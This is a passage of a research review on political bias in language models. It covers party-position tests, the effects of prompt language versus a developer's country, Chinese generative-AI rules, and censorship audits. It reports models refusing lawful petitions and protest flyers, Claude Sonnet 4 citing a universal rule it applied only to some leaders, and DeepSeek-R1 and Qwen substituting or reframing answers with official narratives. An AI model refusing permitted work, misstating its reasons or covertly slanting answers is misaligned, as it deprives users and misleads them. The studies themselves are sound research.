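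The companies' rules are less specific to American politics than their prompts are. OpenAI describes its five faults without mentioning the left or the right, and it reports early signs that the same faults occur in other regions. But a grader in Germany would need a different list of topics and a different idea of which viewpoints are legitimate. Paired prompts would be even harder to adapt, because the seven German parties in a recent benchmark would make 21 pairs for every request, compared with one pair for two parties.

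That benchmark comes from Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, who used the German and Dutch national elections of 2025. It is the clearest counterexample to the claim, together with the Grokipedia audit, which placed politicians from many countries on nine scales, including populism and immigration as well as economics:

| Test | What the judges assess | Who judges | Whose politics |
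|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A single answer | GPT-5 | United States |
| Anthropic | Answers to two opposite requests | Claude | United States |
| Wilde and colleagues | A single answer, by type of question | AI calibrated on experts | News topics; any lean in American terms |
| Stray and colleagues | Approval from each side | American participants | United States |
| *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* | An encyclopedia article | Four AI models | Many countries |
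| Peters and colleagues | A report of one party's position | Three AI models | Germany and the Netherlands |

Peters and colleagues took statements from the Wahl-O-Mat and the StemWijzer, two popular voter guides in which parties explain where they stand. They gave Claude, GPT and Qwen a party's explanation and asked for the party's position on the issue. Judges checked whether each answer was faithful to the explanation, free of praise or condemnation, and no more certain than the evidence allowed. Westerståhl's truth criterion is much the same standard, applied to broadcasters who report a debate.

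In the German test, the models scored about 98 per cent on impartiality but did worse when the evidence was poor. Given two contradictory passages, GPT and Qwen often adopted the first and ignored the conflict. Given no relevant passage, GPT always declined to state a position, while Claude and Qwen often noted that the evidence was missing and then answered from memory. Qwen did this especially often for Die Linke, a left-wing party, and when the evidence was missing it scored 28 points lower for that party than for the others. A model can therefore use impartial wording and still inform voters less reliably about some parties than about others.

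Peters and colleagues also penalised models for softening a party's language. GPT did this most, and Die Linke and the far-right AfD were among the parties most affected, while the centre-left SPD was little affected. GPT softened the language less when the researchers replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A", so it was probably reacting partly to the names. The evidence is weaker than for the other results because the judges agreed less about softening than about other faults, and an AI model had already made the parties' texts more intense when rewriting them. Some of the softening may therefore have brought an answer closer to what the party originally wrote.

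Other definitions would also reward answers that soften a party's position. The one based on Wikipedia's policy requires an even tone without judgemental language, and OpenAI penalises answers that escalate a user's rhetoric. If a party calls the pension law "robbery" and the model reports that the party "has concerns about the law", the answer has an even tone but understates how strongly the party objects. A reporter would avoid this by quoting the word and naming the party that used it.

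## Does the language of the question or the country of the maker matter more?

Some researchers expect the language of a prompt to change a model's answer more than the country of its developer, because a model draws mostly on what people have written in that language. Others expect the developer's country to matter more, because the developer chooses the training text, hires the raters and writes the rules, usually in one country and under its laws. There is good evidence for both views, but on different subjects, and nearly all of it concerns the stance models take. Language often makes the larger difference on questions about China, while the developer's country makes the larger difference on some questions about American policy. On ordinary domestic policy, neither has shown a consistent effect.

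An early test gave little support to the view that the language of the question matters more. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave one of the company's models questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in many countries. By default, the answers were closest to opinions in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not necessarily bring the answers closest to the opinions of that language's speakers. The study tested only one model, so it could not compare makers.

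### Where maker and language overlap

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) make the best-known case for the maker's country in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically important people, such as Edward Snowden, in as many of the six official languages of the United Nations as each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was on a five-point scale. They also used GPT-4 to tag each person with the causes he or she was known for supporting or opposing. This let them calculate which causes each model tended to favour without asking it for an opinion.

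Models from Western companies assessed people known for supporting equality, minorities and human rights relatively favourably, while models from Arab countries assessed them relatively unfavourably. But results differed across the six languages in much the same way as across regions. A single scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the conservative end.

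The effect of the maker's country is hard to separate from that of language. The three Russian models answered only in Russian and English, and the two from Arab countries only in Arabic and English, so a region's average also reflects its languages. Buyl and colleagues call language and region "closely intertwined", and their most striking comparison changes both at once. American models writing in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

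Comparing models from one country in one language avoids the problem. The study found that, in English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok more than Gemini. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was warmer towards people who had championed disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's model towards those who had favoured central planning. The company that makes a model may therefore matter as much as the country.

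The rating step also allows each model's own idea of neutrality to affect the result. A model that treats the official account of a leader as fact might rate a flattering description "neutral", and the study would then record no favour towards that leader.

### Changing one at a time

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, varied the language and the maker separately. From about 13,400 news articles they drew 60 political issues, half about China and half about the United States. They put each issue into 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss or an outline for a report, using three framings and two languages. That made 36,000 prompts, which they gave to two American models and two Chinese ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts on a scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical, with a neutral label in the middle and a separate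 one for refusals. On the China-related issues, the shares in per cent were:

| Model | Wholly favourable, English | Wholly favourable, Chinese | Mostly or wholly critical, English | Mostly or wholly critical, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 22.1 | 33.4 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 39.7 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 | 30.2 | 34.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 10.8 |

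In English, DeepSeek wrote wholly favourable texts 10.9 per cent of the time and Llama 7.0 per cent, a gap of about 4 points. Switching to Chinese added 19 points for DeepSeek and 10 for Llama, which widened the gap to more than 13. Changing languages therefore made more difference than changing from Llama to DeepSeek in English. Llama is also the American model that differs most from DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini gained 16 points in Chinese, nearly as many as DeepSeek, and was more favourable in Chinese than any of the four models was in English.

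Lim and Röttger compared the two effects over all 60 issues using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are. It is zero when they are identical and largest when they have nothing in common. The divergence averaged 0.0663 between the two languages and 0.0559 between the two countries' models. For scale, on a version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1, the overall shift between English and Chinese on China-related issues is about 0.08 for DeepSeek and 0.02 for Llama. Language had a slightly larger effect, but a different list of issues could have reversed the order.

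Language mattered most on issues such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, the Covid-19 pandemic and China's drive for technological self-reliance. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts about Xi's governance in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese. This fits the argument by Waight and colleagues that official text shapes what models learn in Chinese. The maker's country mattered more on issues such as American economic policy and American influence in Latin America.

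On US-related issues, the effect of the language depended on the maker. In Chinese, DeepSeek's share of critical texts rose from 19 to 30 per cent, and Qwen's did the same. Llama's fell slightly, from 18 to 16 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini's from 11 to 8. An average over the four models would hide these opposite effects on the Chinese and American models.

The lists of issues also limit what can be concluded from these numbers. The China-related issues came from American news outlets and included cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade. The US-related issues came from Chinese outlets and included gun violence, but also panda diplomacy and closer ties between China and Russia. A favourable text about either of the last two is hardly favourable to the United States. With only two companies from each country, a difference between the groups could also come from the companies rather than their countries.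 Lim and Röttger therefore call their findings about origin descriptive and do not claim that origin causes the differences.

### What the "neutral" label measures

Lim and Röttger counted a text as neutral if it was balanced or equivocal, giving the example that capitalism has risks and benefits. By this rule, the two-sided reply to the pension question is neutral, the reply based on projections leans towards the government, and the official reply is wholly favourable. The label therefore measures how often a model follows the norm of balance, which is strongest in American journalism. A British broadcaster that gave a weak argument less space would be rated less neutral.

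Read this way, the neutral shares are some of the best available evidence on norms (again in per cent):

| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6 | 63.4 | 54.0 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 46.9 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.9 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen-3 | 67.2 | 52.5 | 58.4 | 44.9 |

When asked in English about US-related issues, the Chinese models were as two-sided as the American ones. In Chinese, the share of neutral texts fell by about 3 points for the American models and by more than 14 for the Chinese models. The American companies may have trained their models to be balanced in a way that carries over into Chinese, while the Chinese companies' Chinese-language training examples may follow another convention. But a stronger stance against American policy could also explain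 the drop, since a more critical model would write fewer balanced texts about it. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could sort the one-sided texts by whether they cite evidence, repeat an official position or simply argue a case.

Declining to answer is another norm, and a single model may follow it more often in one language than in another. Barmettler gave models summaries of Swiss referendums, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98 per cent of them in German but only 54 per cent in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. When it received the full official booklet in German, it refused 13 per cent of the time. In an earlier study that Barmettler cites, Google's Bard refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 per cent in English. Google made both models, so the country of the maker can't explain these differences. It does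 help explain refusals by Chinese models, because Chinese law often requires them.

### What makers add in post-training

Some developers publish a model both before and after post-training, and comparing the two versions shows what the maker added at that stage. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared both versions of seven small models, four of them Chinese. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and which had acted less justifiably. They kept only the scenarios in which models generally named a different country for each question, which removed many cases in which a model just preferred the first option.

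Before post-training, six of the seven models hardly favoured or disfavoured China. Post-training moved six of the seven towards their maker's side. The Western models became more critical of China, and three of the Chinese ones became less critical. Only Alibaba's Qwen ended up strongly in China's favour, going from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1. Two other Chinese models ended close to neutral, and Yi, from the company 01.AI, moved slightly against China. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen about one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. A test that also considers the size of the shifts gives a firmer result. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether the shifts came from examples, ratings or safety training, or whether anyone intended them.

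Their conclusion that geopolitical bias originates in post-training seems to contradict the evidence that pretraining text changes how models describe governments, but both can be right. The scenarios concern invented incidents and leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where official text probably has the most influence. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a model fresh from pretraining may have leanings that don't show up when it chooses between two letters.

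The effect of prompt language was less certain. When prompted in Chinese, five of the seven finished models became more favourable to China, but this could easily be chance. The clearest case was the model from the French company Mistral, which disfavoured France in English and favoured it in French. But in English it put only 9 per cent of its probability on the two permitted answers, so the comparison is unreliable.

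Bladon and Bent also told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible whatever countries were involved. Its odds of choosing China as the country that had acted more justifiably fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple instructions did little to stop models favouring particular countries' accounts of historical events. An instruction to be neutral doesn't specify which norm to follow, and Qwen could only choose one country or the other.

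### Domestic policy and other countries' disputes

Models from different countries seem most likely to differ about governments and their rivals, and they show much less sign of differing on domestic policy. The 66 models that took Barmettler's Swiss voter questionnaire came from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. The maker's country did not significantly predict their positions on a map built from the answers of 184 Swiss members of parliament (p = 0.872). Leading models from different families agreed with one another slightly more than politicians in the same party did (92.3 against 88.6 per cent).

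Barmettler presents this as a test of the claim that models reflect their creators' ideology. It is a good test for questions like whether Switzerland should have a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, on which neither the Chinese nor the US government has an official position to defend. It can't show that Chinese and Western models agree about Hong Kong. The questionnaire was also only in German, so every model drew on the same language. If a user asks about a Swiss pension law in German, choosing Qwen or Claude probably makes little difference to the answer's stance.

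The language of the question can still affect answers on domestic policy, but not in a consistent way. When Barmettler had models vote on 48 referendums in Switzerland's four national languages, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98 per cent of them, Claude on 94 per cent, Llama on 58 per cent and Mistral on 50 per cent. Llama voted Yes 65 per cent of the time in German and 94 per cent in Italian. French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss vote differently on matters such as welfare and the European Union, but the differences between the models' French and German answers did not match those between the voters, though with 48 votes the test could have missed a moderate link.

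Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reached a similar result using the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. On an economic scale from −10 to 10, GPT-3.5 scored almost 5 points further right in French than in English, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored nearly 2 points further left. Qwen's score hardly changed. If French text passed on French opinions about the economy, the models' scores should all have moved in the same direction. Another study, summarised in *We're Cooked!* (2026), found GPT's answers more conservative in the languages of conservative societies. That may be true of some languages, but it poorly predicts how a given model will answer in French. Weeber and her co-authors found hardly any differences across five Western languages.

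Language seems to carry a national view more reliably when two countries that speak different languages are in dispute. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked seven models seven questions about such disputes in the languages of both sides. The model's stance reversed between the two languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7 per cent). GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish. Writers in Chinese and in Turkish, for instance, have a settled account of their own country's disputes, and a model can learn that account and the opposing side's without reconciling the two.

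The same study supports the maker view on questions about the maker's own country. On five English questions about China's conduct, including its treatment of minorities and its rule over Tibet, DeepSeek took Beijing's side every time. Six of the other eight models never did, and Mistral and Gemini did so on one or two questions. Alali and colleagues write that DeepSeek never abandoned its pro-government positions, though their table shows two changes on Xinjiang. A developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco has much more reason to check its model's answers about its own government than about the Aegean, so the training text has more influence on the latter.

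### Why the studies conflict

How favourable DeepSeek's English answers are to Beijing depends heavily on the test. In questions from Alali and colleagues, DeepSeek supported Beijing on all five Chinese issues, while GPT-4o-mini did so on none. In Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, DeepSeek was critical in 34.1 per cent of its English texts about China-related issues, slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini. Alali and colleagues asked outright whether China was justified on a handful of its most sensitive subjects. Lim and Röttger also asked for letters and plot outlines on subjects much less sensitive for the authorities, such as the work culture of young Chinese.

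A forced choice can exaggerate a preference or hide one. When Bladon and Bent let models write a sentence or two before choosing a country, Qwen's odds in favour of China fell from 18:1 to about 2:1, and its actual choices were almost evenly split. The answers from Google's Gemma became much more hostile to China. Many of the questions in Alali and colleagues ended with two country names in brackets, which invited the model to pick one. The models almost always did, but this is weak evidence that they would take a side in ordinary conversation.

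Questionnaires can also make a model look neutral when it is only guessing. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested a very small version of Gemma whose answers pointed left or right exactly as often as chance would predict. Its score was close to the centre of the Political Compass in every language. A model like this would show no effect of language, but only because its answers did not depend on the statements. The order of the options can also affect the score. A model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end.

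Translation could explain some of the differences between languages, since two versions of a question may differ slightly in meaning. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore repeated their test with fresh machine translations of the questionnaire, and 12 of the 13 clearest differences between languages survived. Rewording changed the results more. When they paraphrased the statements within each language, GPT-3.5's shift of about 2 points to the right in Spanish disappeared. In English alone, the paraphrased version moved four of the five models by between 0.9 and 2.5 points on the economic scale, as much as many changes of language did. Part of the apparent effect of Spanish may therefore come from phrasing. The same doubt applies to the reversals over territorial disputes, because every model in that study changed its stance on at least one issue after a simple rewording in English.

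The style of a translation can also carry a point of view. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate their scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, and into French in the style of Agence France-Presse. A model that answered the Chinese version differently may have been reacting to the style of official news, which real users rarely write in, as well as to the language.

Some of these studies also used language models to classify texts or people. Lim and Röttger chose their judge by comparing six candidates with 500 human verdicts, and the chosen model did about equally well in English and Chinese. Alali and colleagues used a small Llama model, which was also one of the models they were testing. People checked only 60 of its more than 3,000 verdicts and found two errors. That is a low rate, but 60 verdicts are too few to show whether errors were more common in texts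 translated from Turkish or Chinese.

New versions of a model can undo a result within a year or two. In French, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 showed a large shift to the right, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 showed smaller shifts to the left. Buyl and colleagues collected their descriptions in 2024, and companies have since replaced most of the models they tested. The tendency to describe China's government more favourably in Chinese has lasted longer, since Waight and colleagues found it again in the leading models of 2026.

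## Chinese rules on what models may say, and the reach of strict speech laws abroad

Chinese rules make developers responsible for their models' answers, which gives them a legal reason to check how the models answer questions about the Chinese government. The rules are detailed enough to show that the state wants chatbots to refuse some questions and give acceptable answers to the rest. Chinese models often do this, even when users download them and run them on their own computers. Several American models are also less likely to criticise governments that punish their critics, but nobody outside the companies knows why.

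### Registration and the national standard

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values". As Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), it also prohibits content that incites separatism, harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability. These prohibitions mainly restrict what developers' models may produce, unlike the Party principle, which requires journalists to speak for the Party.

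Under article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also checks companies after release. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content. Penalties come from existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments to that law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fines and added a general article on AI.

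Companies can test whether a model complies by using a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard's drafters included staff from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. They started from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee had published on 29 February 2024. CSET translated that document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

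The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as privacy, defamation and trade secrets. These are its main figures:

| What the company tests | Minimum size of the test | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training text | Random samples before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
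| Training text after filtering | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the text by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

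Companies must also teach the relevant laws to the people who label examples, and a reviewer must approve every safety-related label. Each company must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week. A company that uses foreign training text must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, though the standard sets no ratio.

The "T" in the standard's name means it is recommended, not compulsory. But it is meant to support registration, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting its model approved. CSET doubts the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

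### Closed questions and approved answers

A company can't pass these tests by having its model refuse everything political. The model must answer at least 95 per cent of the questions sampled from a bank that covers China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", people whom the state honours for dying for the country. An answer can also fail for being too critical, because harming the national image is one of the 31 risks.

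This neutrality norm puts some questions off limits and requires acceptable answers to the others, so it differs from both balance and a general policy of not discussing politics. One-sidedness is not among the 31 risks, so a model that gives only the government's case is not marked down for omitting its opponents' case. Under the standard, companies should still reduce errors and align answers with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That test is sensible for an answer about vaccines, but on a political dispute it could favour the official account, particularly if a company accepts Xi's view that the positive is the mainstream of Chinese society.

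Most of the 31 risks, such as ethnic hatred and the disclosure of personal information, would worry regulators in many countries. The political risks are much vaguer. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. It should therefore answer the pension question, even though the question mentions protesters. The official reply would be the safest. The two-sided reply might also pass, since reporting a forecast about sickness benefits is unlikely to incite anyone. But the company has to write its own criteria for spotting each risk, and a bold answer could get it into much more trouble than a timid one.

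### Which questions Chinese models refuse

In 2023 and 2025, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. They drew the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, from events that censors had removed from social media, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

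Wrong answers are weaker evidence of censorship. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist. Pan and Xu count such inventions as a form of censorship, but models of that period also made up biographies of people nobody had censored. The rates of completely inaccurate answers overlapped, at about 8 to 22 per cent for the Chinese models and 6 to 10 per cent for the American ones.

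Training text might explain the refusals without any deliberate restriction by the companies. State media in that text can make answers more favourable to Beijing, and *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship in every model it tested. To test this explanation, Pan and Xu compared answers in Chinese and English. The models refused more often in Chinese, as the explanation predicts, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, such as ones about regulations.

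The second comparison makes it unlikely that the Chinese models are simply overcautious or poorly built. It is weaker evidence against the training-text explanation, because censors remove text about sensitive subjects in particular. But missing text should lead to vague or mistaken answers, and a model is unlikely to learn to apologise and decline from an absence of news reports. The companies probably added that behaviour themselves, through post-training or filters.

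It is harder to establish whether the law made the models refuse. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less than the others, but it was developed at a university, which may have been less cautious than a company. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't show that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with requests that differed only in the place. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition, and changed the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the percentage of English requests that four models from each country refused:

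| Models | About China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The Chinese model Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about petitions in Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

Support for the government doesn't explain all of these refusals, because the Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in favour of the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests to express support for it. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together, and Liu and colleagues see the same priority in the models' refusals.

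The models were also stricter than that research would suggest, refusing 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Yet three of the four, when asked only to classify such requests, correctly labelled 95 per cent of them as harmless in this respect. Companies may have made the restrictions broad because they fear penalties, although the study can't rule out that the refusals are a side effect of ordinary safety training.

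Refusal counts miss some of the unhelpful answers that Chinese models give in Chinese. In Chinese, 23 per cent of their political answers neither refused nor really helped, compared with 2 per cent in English. In these cases, the models sent users to official channels or added so many qualifications that the answers gave little help.

### Filters and downloaded weights

Some refusals come from software around the model. In tests for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's paid service for programmers sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Such filters can also catch harmless questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. These refusals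 were very rare (18 in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models) and depended on which company's servers ran the model, so a test through one provider may not show what another's users will see.

Running a downloaded model locally avoids the filters on the company's own service, but *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers. The researchers collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored but three American models treated as harmless. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on these questions. In 97 per cent of cases it gave a stock positive statement about China. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it asserted that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times". It openly refused in the other 3 per cent. Because the researchers selected questions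 that R1 censored, these percentages describe the form of the censorship and not how common it is.

The national standard gives companies a reason to build restrictions into the weights. It defines model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing, and requires at least 90 per cent of a sample of it to be acceptable. A company therefore can't rely on a filter alone to catch bad answers. R1 came out before the standard took effect, although TC260-003 already existed.

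The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover only services offered to the public within China, according to article 2 in the law firm Sidley's translation. A company could train a less restricted model for users elsewhere, but it would then have to maintain two models. If it releases the model it trained for China abroad, a user in Berlin gets the same restrictions, though no Chinese rule applies there.

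The form of these restrictions may be changing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine downloadable models that can describe images. They showed them politically sensitive pictures and also asked about some of the subjects in words. An AI judge recorded whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the government's account. One such answer described tanks on the avenue by Tiananmen Square as a military parade. These are the percentages for four generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

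| Model | Refusals | Answers that advance the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6 | 33.0 |

This is what one would expect from companies that must limit refusals and still avoid critical answers, but the study did not test that explanation. The typical answer also became about four times as long, which left more room for an official phrase, and the models differed in size and design. The judge missed more than half of the cases that at least two of three human experts flagged, so the true rates may be higher. The experts often disagreed about what counted as advancing the official account.

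If the trend is real, it makes the norm harder for users to notice. They may not suspect that a fluent description of a parade leaves anything out, whereas after a refusal they would know something was missing and could ask elsewhere.

### Protest flyers requested from Australia

A model might also apply a country's speech laws to users who live outside it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for signs of this. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta pays for it through a trust but had no role in the research. In March 2026 the Board queried ten models from six companies, in English and from Australia. It used Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the content filters they add.

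The Board compared five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five places that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each, it asked models for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, such as the leader by name and the government as a whole. It counted a flyer or limerick that contained no criticism as a refusal. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones.

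The models were not generally more reluctant to discuss the restrictive countries. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, they declined 41 per cent of the time for both groups of countries. They also refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence, wherever the target was.

The averages hide large differences between models. The Board gives these percentages for refusals of flyers and limericks:

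| Model | Permissive countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote criticism of anyone, while GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests in each group, so two quite different norms both produced equal treatment. An American company can therefore build a model without this gap, whatever its training text contains.

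Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes cited a general rule when it refused. It declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and wrote that it could not make such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, and none against Xi, the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king. A rule against attacking any leader would be neutral, though restrictive. A model that cites the rule only for some leaders misleads users about how it treats the others. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to why it refused.

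When models did answer, their opinions also differed. They were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The advice against protesting in restrictive countries was often a warning rather than praise, with 57 per cent of the explanations mentioning risk, compared with 12 per cent for the same advice in permissive countries. Llama 4 Maverick advised users against both supporting restrictive governments and protesting against them.

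DeepSeek's models favoured the Chinese authorities much more directly. DeepSeek-V3 did so in all 60 of its opinions about them, and DeepSeek-R1 in 84 per cent of 56. Both ran on Google's servers with the filters off, so a filter on DeepSeek's own website can't be the cause. R1 gave a favourable opinion of the Turkish authorities only 2 per cent of the time, so it did not favour every government with strict speech laws.

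### Law, caution or training text

The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the causes of the gap. It suggests that some of it may come from the models' training text, and that the more consistent patterns probably come from post-training. Company policy on legal risk could also contribute. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, in almost all its explanations about Thailand and Cambodia, but it could have learned that connection from news reports as easily as from an instruction.

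Speech laws alone don't explain the results very well. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every requested flyer against Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces its laws against insulting the authorities. Taiwan protects criticism, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about its authorities, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive countries. Caution about anything connected with Chinese politics would explain the Taiwan result better than Taiwanese law does.

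The wording of the requests may explain some of the models' caution. Each flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, and none mentioned Australia. A model could reasonably have inferred that the user was in Thailand, where a flyer against the king can lead to prison. Concern for such a user is legitimate, but a warning would have protected them without withholding the flyer. The Board worries that a demonstrator in Brisbane might get less help with a protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but it did not request a flyer for a protest in Brisbane, so this remains a guess. The limericks are a better test because those requests didn't suggest where the user was, and most models refused them less often than the flyers.

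The experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests that the American models were cautious about protest. They refused 15.0 per cent of requests to organise people and only 0.5 per cent of requests to express an opinion. They refused to help organise against a government nearly three times as often as in favour of one. If they had absorbed a ban on criticism, they should have refused more of the requests that only voiced criticism, as the Chinese models did. But these requests also placed the activity in Chinese cities, so they can't show how the models would treat a critic of Beijing who lives abroad.

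Osmonbekov reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026) that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomed the study, but noted in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) that it leaves open whether companies are giving in to government requests. He also reported a 45 per cent refusal rate for China.

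The remedy depends on why a model is cautious. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher in Barcelona whom Tang quoted in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), wants developers to stop treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent voices. That could help if the caution comes from training text, but not if it comes from a rule the company added later. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish government requests that affect their models and to tell users which law or policy is behind a refusal. A company could easily do this for a restriction it had written down, but if the model learned its caution from millions of web pages, the company might not know which law, if any, was involved.

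## European Union and United States rules on neutrality

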